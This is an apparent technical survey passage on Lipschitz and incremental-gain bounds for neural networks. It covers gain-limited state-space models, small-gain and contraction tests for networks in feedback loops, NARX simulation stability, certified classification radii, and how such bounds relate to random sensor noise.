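*L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) builds SSMs whose ℓ2 gain never exceeds a number γ chosen before training. It starts by directly parameterising cores with a gain of at most γᵢ, based on the matrix test for recurrent networks without its activation terms. For a core with one state, eigenvalue λ and D = 0, the test becomes |CB| ≤ γᵢ(1 − |λ|). A state with λ = 0.999 can therefore meet a gain limit of 1, but only if the product of its input weight B and output weight C is at most 0.001 in absolute value.

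Training can choose γᵢ and ζᵢ freely in every layer. To compensate, the model scales the decoder, its final linear map, so that the decoder's norm, the first linear map's norm and all the factors 1 + γᵢζᵢ multiply to exactly γ. With six layers and γᵢζᵢ = 1, the layer factors multiply to 2⁶ = 64, so the scaling includes a division by 64. Because the cores are linear and μ is Lipschitz, γ also bounds the incremental gain. As with any product bound, the true gain may be much lower.

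Massai and colleagues offer two types of core. The dense type can represent almost every square linear system that satisfies the gain limit, but it must process time steps one at a time. The diagonal type can process all time steps in parallel, but it cannot represent some systems within the limit. They tested both on data from a linear system with eight inputs and a gain of 3, using limits from 1 to 12. The dense core had the lower error at every limit and recovered the gain of 3 once the limit was somewhat above 3. The diagonal core's gain stayed well below 3 even under the looser limits. *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (Zakwan, Massai and colleagues, 2026) uses a parallel version to control a group of mobile robots.

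### Selective state-space models

The theorem behind L2RU requires the matrices of each core to stay the same at every step. In selective models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, the input determines how much the state keeps, what the layer writes to it and what it reads from it:

h⁺ = a(u)h + b(u)u, y = c(u)h⁺.

Here a(u) lies between 0 and 1, while b(u) and c(u) can grow at least in proportion to u. The current input contributes c(u)b(u)u to the output, and this term can grow like u³. The layer therefore has no finite gain, and so no finite incremental gain. This happens because the layer multiplies parts of its input by each other, as attention does when it computes scores.

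For bounded inputs, a(u) stays below some number less than 1. The state then contracts and remains bounded, and splitting the products as in the section on gated networks gives a finite incremental gain. A minimal selective neuron shows how large it can be:

h⁺ = s(u₁)h + u₂, with |u₁| ≤ v and |u₂| ≤ 1,

where s is the sigmoid. The state can reach 1/(1 − s(v)) = 1 + eᵛ. A change of δ in u₁ changes the gate by at most δ/4, so the next state changes by at most (1 + eᵛ)δ/4. The geometric series then bounds the incremental ℓ∞ gain from u₁ to the state by ¼(1 + eᵛ)².

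At v = 5 this bound is about 5,600, while the true gain is e⁵ ≈ 148. The bound is loose because it combines the sigmoid's steepest slope, at a gate value of 1/2, with a state that only a gate near 1 can build up. Without a limit on u₁, the true gain is infinite. A normalisation layer before the selective layer can provide this limit, as it does for attention, but v then depends on the trained weights, and the gain grows exponentially with v.

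## What happens when the network is in a feedback loop or reads its own output?

A network's gain limits how much a disturbance can grow between input and output. In a feedback loop, the output affects later inputs, so the disturbance can pass through the network repeatedly. For example, a network that steers a robot changes what the robot's sensors measure next, and a forecasting network may take its own last forecast as input.

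### The small-gain theorem

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Let H₁ be a plant and H₂ a network that reads the plant's output y:

e = d + H₂(y), y = H₁(e).

Here d is an outside disturbance and e is the plant's total input. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the incremental gains of the plant and the network. Run two copies of the loop from the same starting state with different disturbances, and measure the differences up to some time T. The two equations give

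‖Δe‖ ≤ ‖Δd‖ + γ₂‖Δy‖ and ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ₁‖Δe‖,

so ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ₁‖Δd‖ + γ₁γ₂‖Δy‖. If the loop gain γ₁γ₂ is below 1, the last term can move to the left side:

‖Δy‖ ≤ γ₁/(1 − γ₁γ₂) · ‖Δd‖.

This is the incremental small-gain theorem. Its proof assumes that the loop equations have a solution. *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* (Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues, 2024) derives the existence of a solution from the same condition. For a fixed d, the map that sends e to d + H₂(H₁(e)) shrinks distances by the factor γ₁γ₂, so applying it repeatedly converges to the only solution. The version for ordinary gains, as in *Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (2021), has to assume a unique solution, because an ordinary gain does not limit the distance between two outputs. If the loop contains a delay of at least one step, a solution always exists because it can be computed step by step.

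The plant x⁺ = 0.5x + e with output x has gain 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With a network of gain 0.4 in feedback, the loop gain is 0.8 and the closed-loop gain is at most 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. The network 0.4 tanh(x) comes arbitrarily close to this bound, because for small signals the loop is almost x⁺ = 0.9x + d.

With a network of gain 0.5, the loop gain is 1 and the theorem does not establish whether the loop is stable. No test that uses only the gains of the plant and the network can do so, because two networks with gain 0.5 can produce different results. The network 0.5x turns the loop into the running total x⁺ = x + d, which has no finite gain. The network −0.5x cancels the plant's memory and leaves x⁺ = d, which has a gain of 1.

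A loop gain of exactly 1 can be a problem even if no pair of signals reaches it. Chaffey and colleagues give the example y = −arctan(u − y). The arctangent always brings two different inputs closer together, but its slope at zero is 1, so the loop's amplification grows without limit as the input u approaches zero. The same happens with the neuron tanh(x + u).

### Using the sign of the feedback

The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary. Connect the same plant to the network −tanh(x):

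x⁺ = 0.5x − tanh(x) + d.

The network's gain is 1 and the loop gain is 2, so the loop fails the small-gain test, which requires a loop gain below 1. But the loop is still contracting, because the slope of the closed-loop map 0.5x − tanh(x) stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The closed-loop gain is therefore 2, the same as the plant's alone.

A matrix test can prove contraction because it keeps the slope inequality of the activation. Write w = tanh(x) and use V = Δx² as the storage function. With equal disturbances, Δx⁺ = 0.5Δx − Δw, and multiplying out gives

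V⁺ − V + 2Δw(Δx − Δw) = −½Δx² − (Δw − ½Δx)².

Slope restriction makes the third term on the left non-negative, so V at least halves at every step. The gain alone guarantees only |Δw| ≤ |Δx|, which permits Δw = −Δx, and the difference would then grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. For a larger plant and network, a solver can apply the matrix test for recurrent networks with the plant's equations included.

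Chaffey and colleagues describe another way to handle loops that exceed the small-gain limit. They multiply the feedback by a number τ and raise τ gradually from 0 to 1. If a single γ bounds the incremental gain at every τ, the full loop has a solution for every finite-energy input and a gain of at most γ. Each small increase in τ adds only a little feedback, so the small-gain theorem covers that step. In the example, the slope of 0.5x − τ·tanh(x) stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for every τ, so γ = 2 works. *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) uses the same gradual increase to prove finite incremental gain for loops that the small-gain theorem does not cover.

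ReLU satisfies more inequalities than slope restriction provides. Its output w is never negative and never below its input v, so w and w − v are both at least zero. The product of any two such numbers is also at least zero, even if they come from different times:

w(t) · (w(s) − v(s)) ≥ 0.

In *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025) add these products to the matrix test for a linear system with one ReLU in feedback. They prove that the resulting family of inequalities contains the Zames–Falb multipliers, the standard family for slope-restricted functions. In their numerical examples, the expanded test certified stability over a wider range, sometimes much wider. The certificate proves that the state returns to zero, but not that the incremental gain is finite, because the difference between two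 ReLU outputs can be negative and so the new inequalities do not apply to pairs of trajectories.

### Loops with thousands of layers

A full matrix test of a loop has at least one row per neuron, so it runs out of memory as networks grow. The small-gain test needs only the network's Lipschitz bound, but it ignores the direction of the feedback. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, from September 2026, develops a compromise between the two tests.

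The method splits the large condition into one for the plant and one for the network. The two share a quadratic inequality that summarises the network:

ΔξᵀY₁Δξ + 2ΔξᵀY₃Δw + ΔwᵀY₂Δw ≤ 0,

where ξ collects the signals that enter the network and w is its output. Setting Y₃ to zero and making Y₁ and Y₂ multiples of the identity matrix gives a plain Lipschitz bound, and with it the small-gain test. The matrix Y₃ carries information about direction. For the single tanh neuron, the slope inequality is the case Y₁ = 0, Y₂ = 1 and Y₃ = −½.

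The algorithm first runs a fast Lipschitz estimator, which fixes the multipliers of all layers except the last. Next, it solves for Y₂, Y₃, the last layer's multipliers and the storage function, then improves Y₁ while holding the other network variables fixed. It repeats this for up to ten rounds. The matrices it solves for depend on the plant and the width of the last two layers, but not on the number of layers. If the algorithm finds no certificate, it returns "unknown", which does not mean the loop is unstable.

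The experiments ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Each network had 50 neurons per layer, and each loop also contained an uncertain component representing modelling error. The table shows upper bounds on the incremental ℓ2 gain for a plant with one state variable. The tight network bound comes from EP-LipSDP, which reaches the same optimum as LipSDP with less memory. The fast bound comes from ECLipsE-GC, a variant of ECLipsE-Fast.

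| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix test | 6.48 | 6.41 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Small gain, tight network bound | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.35 | out of memory |
| New method, tight network bound | 6.51 | 6.46 | 6.49 | out of memory |
| Small gain, fast network bound | 9.28 | 8.11 | 9.47 | 7.61 |
| New method, fast network bound | 7.75 | 7.03 | 7.88 | 6.92 |

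With the tight network bound, the new method came within 1 per cent of the full test wherever the full test could run. Its advantage over the small-gain test was larger for a plant with five state variables, where the bounds at 5,000 layers were 7.72 for the new method and 10.29 for small gain. Running times were comparable to those of the small-gain test, but they cover only one check at the final gain value and exclude the search for that value. With the original ECLipsE as the estimator, a check at 5,000 layers took more than an hour.

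A more realistic example involved two spacecraft docking. A standard linear controller steered a 12-kilogram craft, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrected the controller's commands. Each thruster's strength could be off by up to 5 per cent. The full test gave an upper bound of 1.15 on the gain from thrust disturbances to position and velocity, compared with 1.23 from the new method and 1.79 from small gain.

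A loop's trajectories can converge to each other without settling at a fixed value. In a counterexample from the paper, a factor alternates between 0.7 and 0.6, as in x⁺ = 0.7x + 1 followed by x⁺ = 0.6x + 1. All trajectories converge to one that alternates forever between about 2.76 and 2.93.

### A predictor that reads its own output

A simulator built from a one-step predictor starts from a known state, predicts the next one, and uses that prediction as the new state. This is a feedback loop through a one-step delay. The delay has a gain of 1, so the loop gain is the predictor's Lipschitz constant L.

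Let f be the predictor and F the true system, and suppose that f is wrong by at most ε at every state the true system visits. If the simulated state is off by E_k after k steps, then

E_{k+1} ≤ |f(simulated) − f(true)| + |f(true) − F(true)| ≤ L·E_k + ε.

Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives a geometric series:

E_k ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^{k−1}) = ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1.05, the bound is about 2,610ε after 100 steps and 346,000ε after 200. For L = 1, it grows by ε per step. For L = 0.95, it never exceeds ε/(1 − 0.95) = 20ε.

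ε is a worst-case error, whereas the error measured in training is usually an average. A simulator can therefore have a low average error and still go wrong after passing through one region where its predictions are poor.

Making L smaller does not always help, because the true system may amplify differences. Suppose F moves two states that are D apart to 1.05D apart, while f has L = 0.95. The predictor f leaves them at most 0.95D apart, so its error is at least 0.05D at one of the two states. The long-run bound of 20ε is then at least D, which is too large to guarantee that the simulator distinguishes the two states.

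### Neural NARX models

Many industrial models predict the next output from the last N outputs and inputs. If the predictor is a feedforward network, engineers call the model a neural NARX model (nonlinear autoregressive with exogenous inputs). Its state is the list of the N most recent output-input pairs, so engineers don't have to estimate a hidden state. In a long simulation, the outputs in this list are the model's own predictions.

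*Stability of discrete-time feed-forward neural networks in NARX configuration* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) studies networks that predict the next output from the past N inputs and outputs. It proves that, if the activations have Lipschitz constant 1, such a network is input-to-state stable (ISS) and incrementally input-to-state stable (δISS) when the product of its layers' spectral norms is below 1/√N. This limit is about 0.45 for N = 5 and 0.2 for N = 25.

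Their storage function gives the newest pair on the list a weight of N, the next a weight of N − 1, and so on down to 1 for the oldest. Suppose two simulations have the same inputs and their lists differ by Δx. At each step, every pair moves down one place and loses one unit of weight, which reduces the storage by exactly |Δx|². The new prediction enters with weight N and adds at most NL²|Δx|², so the storage shrinks if L < 1/√N. This step uses only the Lipschitz constant of f, so a tighter bound such as LipSDP's can replace the product of the norms.

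No condition that depends only on L and N can allow a larger L. A model that predicts the average of its last N outputs has L = 1/√N, and it repeats a constant value forever. But many stable models exceed this limit. For example, a model that multiplies the oldest of its last N outputs by 0.9 is stable for any N, although its L of 0.9 is greater than 1/√N from N = 2 onwards.

The condition also counts the weights on past inputs, although these weights cannot cause instability because the model does not produce its own inputs. In the model y(t+1) = 0.1y(t) + 5u(t−1), the effect of the starting state fades almost at once, but the model fails the test because of the weight of 5. Recording the input in units 100 times smaller reduces that weight to 0.05, and the same model passes. Bonassi and colleagues suggest adding the condition to the training loss. The scaling of the data would then affect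 which models training can find.

### Bounded but wrong

A simulation can also go wrong while staying within a plausible range. Suppose the true system is x⁺ = tanh(0.95x), whose state decays to zero, and the model has learned x⁺ = tanh(1.05x). Along a true trajectory that starts at 0.01, the model's one-step error never exceeds 0.001. But when the model is simulated from the same starting point, its state rises and settles at 0.37. Every value lies between −1 and 1, so an overflow check would not detect the error.

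If we swap the two, the true system rests at 0.37 and the model decays to zero. The model is contracting with L = 0.95 and passes any stability test. Its one-step error at the true resting state is about 0.032, so the bound of 20ε is 0.65. The actual error of 0.37 is within the bound, even though the model's long-run behaviour is completely wrong.

Stability constraints prevent runaway errors, as Kojima and Okamoto's blood-glucose test showed. Whether a bounded simulation is also correct depends on ε, and checking this requires comparing the simulation with long records of the real system.

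### Controllers with a prescribed gain

The small-gain theorem suggests a simple way to train a safe controller. If the plant has a gain of at most γ₁, the controller can be a network whose gain stays below 1/γ₁ for all weights. Training can then minimise any loss, and the loop remains stable at every step.

Zakwan and colleagues do this with an L2RU, the state-space model with a built-in gain limit. They report a gain of 18.573 for a wheeled robot and limit the controller's gain to about 1/18.57, or 0.054. In simulation, four robots reached their goals without hitting obstacles or each other, and the limit caused no appreciable loss of performance.

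In the robot model printed in the paper, each step adds the velocities to the position and heading, so a single pulse of forward speed displaces the robot permanently. Like the running total, this model has no finite ℓ2 gain. The stated plant gain can therefore hold only for a modified model, such as a robot with its own stabilising controller, or for runs of limited length.

Estimating the plant's gain from data does not solve this problem because, as Zakwan and colleagues note, a finite set of simulations gives only a lower bound, which is not enough for a guarantee. If the estimate is 2 but the true gain is 2.1, a controller with a gain of 0.49 passes the test even though the true loop gain is 1.03.

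A different arrangement can remove the small-gain limit. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, start from a plant that is stable, possibly thanks to an existing controller, and add a model that predicts its measurements. The network reads only the prediction errors, the "surprises". For the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u + d, where u is the control signal, the predictor is x̂⁺ = 0.5x̂ + u. Subtracting the two gives

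(x − x̂)⁺ = 0.5(x − x̂) + d.

The control signal cancels out, so the network's output never returns to its input. Any network with a finite gain therefore keeps the loop stable, although a large gain can still amplify disturbances. A network with a gain of 100 gives a closed-loop gain of at most 2(1 + 100 × 2) = 402. If the network read x directly, the small-gain theorem would guarantee stability only if the network's gain were less than 0.5.

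Barbara and colleagues call this design the Youla-REN, after the Youla parameterisation, a classical description of all stabilising linear controllers, and the recurrent equilibrium network (REN) they train. They prove that, for linear plants, the design with a contracting, Lipschitz network can represent every controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz.

The cancellation can fail if the plant is nonlinear and some disturbances are unknown. In one counterexample, the plant is x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + d and the predictor uses the same equation without d. The prediction error then depends on x̂, and therefore on u. With a steep enough network and a constant disturbance of 2, two copies of the loop settle into different trajectories. The prediction error cannot exceed 4 in the long run, because at most half of it carries over to the next step, where the disturbance adds 2. The loop therefore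 stays bounded but is no longer contracting.

An inaccurate model also lets some of the control signal back into the surprises, so a milder small-gain limit applies again. Barbara and colleagues tested this on a cart balancing a pole whose mass could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. A filter in front of the network allowed it more gain at some frequencies than at others. The network's Lipschitz bound was 1.7 when it read surprises and 0.15 when it read the measurements directly. The filter in the design that read surprises was also 20 times stronger, so that design's total permitted gain was about 230 times as large at every frequency. The controller with the tighter limit performed far worse.

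Some LSTM controllers trained without a stability guarantee kept the pole balanced for the length of the training runs but became unstable in a test six times as long. In another test, on a linear system that is hard to stabilise, networks without a guarantee did better than the original controller over the 100-second training runs but became unstable when the runs continued. The Youla-REN stayed stable in both tests.

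## What does a bound say about tolerance of input noise?

Sensor noise changes a network's input, so the incremental gain limits how much the noise can change the output. If the incremental ℓ2 gain is γ, the energy of the output error up to any time is at most γ² times the energy of the noise up to that time. Dividing both energies by the number of steps and taking square roots shows that the root mean square (RMS) of the error is at most γ times the RMS of the noise. For example, noise with an RMS of 0.1 causes an output error with an RMS of at most 0.1γ, however long the noise lasts.

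A bound on the RMS error still allows large errors at single steps. No single error can exceed the square root of the total error energy, but for noise that stays within ±0.1 for T steps, this limit is 0.1γ√T, where γ is the incremental ℓ2 gain, so it grows with T. A limit on the largest error that doesn't grow with T requires the incremental ℓ∞ gain. For example, the filter y(t) = u(t) + u(t−1) − u(t−2) has an ℓ2 gain of √5 and an ℓ∞ gain of 3. If the noise stays within ±0.1, the RMS error is at most 0.1√5 ≈ 0.22, but the error at a single step can reach 0.3.

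### From a score margin to a certified radius

A classifier's scores change gradually, but its label jumps, so the bound on the scores has to be compared with the margin m, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Let the scores F(x) have Lipschitz constant L, let y be the winning class and let j be any other class. An input change δ changes the scores by a vector Δ with |Δ| ≤ L|δ|. The gap between the two classes then changes by

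|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2 |Δ| ≤ √2 L|δ|.

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the winner falls by as much as the rival rises. Since every gap starts at m or more, the label cannot change as long as

|δ| < m/(√2 L).

The right side is the certified radius. With L = 1 and scores of 2.0, 1.3 and −0.5, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network. Luo and colleagues prove a version for other norms. When changes in both inputs and scores are measured by the largest change in any one entry, the factor is 2 instead of √2.

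Bounding the score differences directly can give a larger radius, because the Lipschitz constant of F_y − F_j is at most √2 L and may be well below it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) treats a classifier with N classes as N − 1 two-class problems, each with its own radius, and takes the smallest radius.

Rescaling the scores multiplies m and L by the same factor, so the radius doesn't change. *LiST* (2026) uses this fact to reinterpret the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the training loss is computed, as a change in L.

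Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on a photograph from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but an input change of length 0.07 is enough to remove it. The margin therefore falls by about 146 per unit of distance, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 103. The other network has a constant of at most 1 and a certified radius of 0.24, so its margin is about 0.34. Although this margin is 30 times smaller, the network tolerates any change shorter than 0.24, which is more than three times the length of the change that removes ResNet-56's margin.

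The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently, and the actual distance may be much larger. The certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, so if a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, it will make the same mistake on every image within that radius.

### How much accuracy can a network certify?

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *LiST* explains that the true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under attack, because an attack can miss the worst change to an image.

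Hu and colleagues reported that their network, LipNeXt, had the highest certified accuracy so far among networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound for most of the radii they tested. LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, and its optimiser moves along the set of such matrices instead of computing them from free parameters. It combines neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the image sideways, which preserves lengths exactly. The table compares LipNeXt with a network of almost-orthogonal layers from 2022 and with BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025. Figures are percentages, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

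| Network and images | Unchanged images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-orthogonal, CIFAR-10 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt with generated images, CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| LipNeXt with generated images, CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

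The almost-orthogonal network is the least accurate on unchanged CIFAR-10 images, but it beats both newer networks at radius 0.42 when none of the three has extra training data. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature in the training loss raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

At the larger radii, more parameters helped only when the training set grew too. Without generated images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 45.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.42, while the version with 256 million certified 43.3 per cent. The best CIFAR-10 row in the table comes from a network with 512 million parameters and a training set extended with images from a diffusion model.

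ImageNet, with its larger photographs and 1,000 classes, is much harder. A LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters labelled 57.0 per cent of the images correctly and certified 41.2 per cent at radius 0.14. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, labelled 41.0 per cent correctly and certified 22.4 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for an earlier Lipschitz network.

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a change of length 0.14 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.0025, or about two thirds of one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, a common size for ImageNet, a radius of 1 also allows about two thirds of a step per number.

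A certificate can also be wrong because of an error in the program that computes it. The radius has L in its denominator, so a program that underestimates L reports too large a radius. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors of this kind in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but an attack found adversarial examples within that distance for more images than the certifier had left uncertified.

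Rounding can invalidate a certificate even if L is correct, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the deployed network rounds at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program. An adversary who controls the weights can make that program issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding and takes only milliseconds per input on densely connected networks.

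### Random noise in many dimensions

The certified radius holds even in the worst direction, which random noise almost never takes. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 on each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length that is the sum of 3,072 terms averaging 0.01. Nearly every draw therefore has a length close to 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, which is much larger than any radius in the table.

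Suppose that the nearest decision boundary is flat and 0.24 away. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part has a standard deviation of 0.1 in any number of dimensions. It exceeds 0.24, and so changes the label, in only about 0.8 per cent of draws, even though the whole noise vector is 23 times as long as the largest possible certified radius.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) measured this effect for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs. The worst-case change had length 0.1, while random noise had to be at least 15 times as long to have a 1 per cent chance of changing the label. The calculation for a flat boundary gives a factor of about 21. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries do not curve too much, and to adversaries who can choose the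 change only within a random subspace. For a flat boundary at distance r in d dimensions, an adversary limited to a random k-dimensional subspace needs a change of length about r√(d/k). With r = 0.24, d = 3,072 and k = 30, the length is about 2.4.

A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee about random noise without any assumption about the boundary. Let f be a single output with constant L. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, covered in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), limits the variance of f under the noise to σ² times the average squared length of its gradient. The gradient is never longer than L, so the standard deviation of the output is at most Lσ in any dimension. If f is rarely steep, the average squared length is far below L² and the output varies much less.

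Large deviations are rare too. By the Gaussian concentration inequality, the probability that f exceeds its mean by t or more is at most

exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

For t = 3Lσ this is 1.1 per cent, and for t = 5Lσ about 4 in a million.

Both inequalities describe how the noisy output spreads around its mean, but this mean can differ from the output without noise. The difference is at most L times the average length of the noise, or about Lσ√d. The function f(x) = |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, comes close to this limit at x = 0. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 inputs, noise moves the output from 0 to about 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Real networks contain such functions. For instance, LipNeXt's last pooling layer computes the norm of each channel over the whole image.

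The mean margin of the original label, m̄, is easy to estimate, though, by running the classifier on noisy copies of an image. The margin counts as negative whenever another class wins. Its Lipschitz constant is at most √2 L, so noise changes the label with probability at most exp(−m̄²/(4L²σ²)). For L = 1, σ = 0.1 and m̄ = 0.34, this is about 5.6 per cent. With the same L and σ, a hundred copies are enough to estimate m̄ with a standard error of at most 0.014.

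All of this assumes that the noise in different pixels is independent. *A Covariance Representation and an Elementary Proof of the Gaussian Concentration Inequality* (Houdré, 2024) proves the concentration inequality for Gaussian noise with any correlations, replacing Lσ with the largest standard deviation that the noise can produce along a gradient of f. If a flickering lamp brightens every pixel by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the output's standard deviation can reach Lσ√d, or 5.5L for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with at most 0.1L for independent noise of the same strength in each pixel.

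Randomised smoothing works in the opposite direction and turns tolerance of random noise into a worst-case guarantee. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the label with the most votes. If the top two labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified radius of this vote is

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a Gaussian. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32, although a typical noise vector has a length of about 14 for a CIFAR-10 image. Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate in disguise. After conversion by Ψ⁻¹, each probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the input, even if the original classifier has no finite constant. The drawbacks are that each prediction takes many runs, and that the guarantee holds only with a chosen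 level of confidence because the probabilities are estimates.

### Noise that lasts over time

In a system with memory, the amplification depends on how the noise at one step relates to the noise at the next. The filter y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) + u(t) has a gain of 10. White noise, which is independent from step to step, reaches the output as a sum of independent terms with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The variances of independent terms add up, so the output variance is

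σ²(1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = σ²/0.19,

and the standard deviation is 2.29σ. Other kinds of input error give different factors:

| Input error | Long-run amplification |
|---|---|
| Constant offset | 10 |
| Random drift with correlation 0.9 between steps | 7.1 |
| White noise | 2.29 |
| Error that changes sign at every step | 0.53 |

A sensor calibration offset of 0.1 therefore causes over four times as much output error here as white noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A data sheet that gives only the sensor's RMS error would not distinguish the two.

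The Gaussian inequality also covers nonlinear recurrent networks. The output at time t is a function of all the inputs so far. If the incremental ℓ2 gain is γ, this function has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ, because the squared output change at time t is one term in the sum that γ bounds. White Gaussian noise therefore gives each output a standard deviation of at most γσ, no matter how long the network has been running. For the filter, this bound is 10σ, while the true value is 2.29σ. A gain defined by comparing the output at a single time with the energy of the input would give the exact value.

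Noise can also shift the mean here. If every step shrinks state differences by a factor ρ, and an input change moves the next state by at most b times the size of that change, then noise in k input channels shifts the mean state by at most bσ√k/(1 − ρ), a limit that also does not grow with time.

### Weighting the bound by frequency

Engineers often know which frequencies the noise occupies, and a bound can take this into account. Revay and colleagues describe how to do so with a recurrent equilibrium network R whose incremental gain is at most γ. Put a stable filter W₂ in front of the network and the inverse of a filter W₁ behind it. For any input difference Δu and the resulting output difference Δy, the combined model satisfies

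‖W₁Δy‖ ≤ γ‖W₂Δu‖.

The model remains contracting if W₁ has a stable inverse. W₂ determines which input changes count towards the bound, and W₁ determines which output errors count most.

For example, let W₂ average each input with the previous one, let W₁ change nothing, and let γ be 10. Averaging doesn't change a constant offset of 0.1, so the bound allows an RMS output error of up to 1. An error that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 cancels in the average after the first step, and its effect on the output fades. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of white noise from 0.1 to 0.071, which lowers the limit to 0.71. An unweighted bound of 10 would give a limit of 1 in all three cases.

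The filter has the same effect on noise as on a real signal at the same frequency. If a robot has to react to a sudden obstacle, a W₂ that suppresses fast changes also weakens the robot's reading of the obstacle.

### Two networks under attack

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether networks with lower Lipschitz bounds tolerate more input noise in practice. They trained two small ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, both with about 45 per cent accuracy on unchanged images. One had a limit on its weight matrices and a bound of 15.2. The other had only weight decay, which mildly pulls all weights towards zero, and a bound of 7,618.8. They then used an attack to change 2,000 test images by increasing Euclidean distances.

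The network with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger changes to the images. Its average probability for the correct class was lower on unchanged images but fell slowly as the attack grew, while the other network's dropped sharply.

Both bounds use the RMS norm for inputs and outputs. With 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, they correspond to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. Certifying a radius of 0.1 therefore requires a margin of 0.12 for the first network and 61 for the second. The attack results are consistent with this difference, but they come from a single pair of networks that also differed in their training algorithm, so they do not isolate the effect of the bound.

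It also concerns worst-case changes to still images. The F16 tests of recurrent equilibrium networks also searched for the most damaging input, so their sensitivity figures do not predict the error under ordinary sensor noise. The filter's factors of 10 for the worst-case input and 2.29 for random noise suggest how much the two errors can differ.

### When the bound and the noise do not match

A network that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and tolerates all noise. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a network that always outputs "cat" has a certified accuracy of 10 per cent at every radius. Reports of a low bound therefore need to include accuracy, or prediction error if the output is a number.

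A large or infinite bound does not prove that a network is fragile. The neuron x⁺ = tanh(2x + u) has an infinite incremental gain, but once its state has settled near 0.96, small white noise in the input makes the state fluctuate less than a tenth as much as the input. Proving fragility requires a pair of nearby inputs with very different outputs, which attacks are designed to find.

The norm can also be a poor measure of how much a disturbance matters. If the left half of a CIFAR-sized image is black and the right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel switches 96 values between 0 and 1. That is a Euclidean distance of 9.8, about 70 times the radius of 0.14, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Conversely, adding one black pixel to a white greyscale scan changes the input by a distance of only 1, but that pixel could be a decimal point. A classifier with a certified radius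 above 1 would be guaranteed to predict the same class with or without it.

For text, Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced the Euclidean norm with the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Luo and colleagues describe the resulting method, LipsLev, which trains convolutional text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in this distance. The certified radius is therefore a number of character edits, such as typing errors. Replacing a word with a long synonym can exceed this radius even though the meaning stays the same, while adding "not" can reverse the meaning with only four edits, counting the space.
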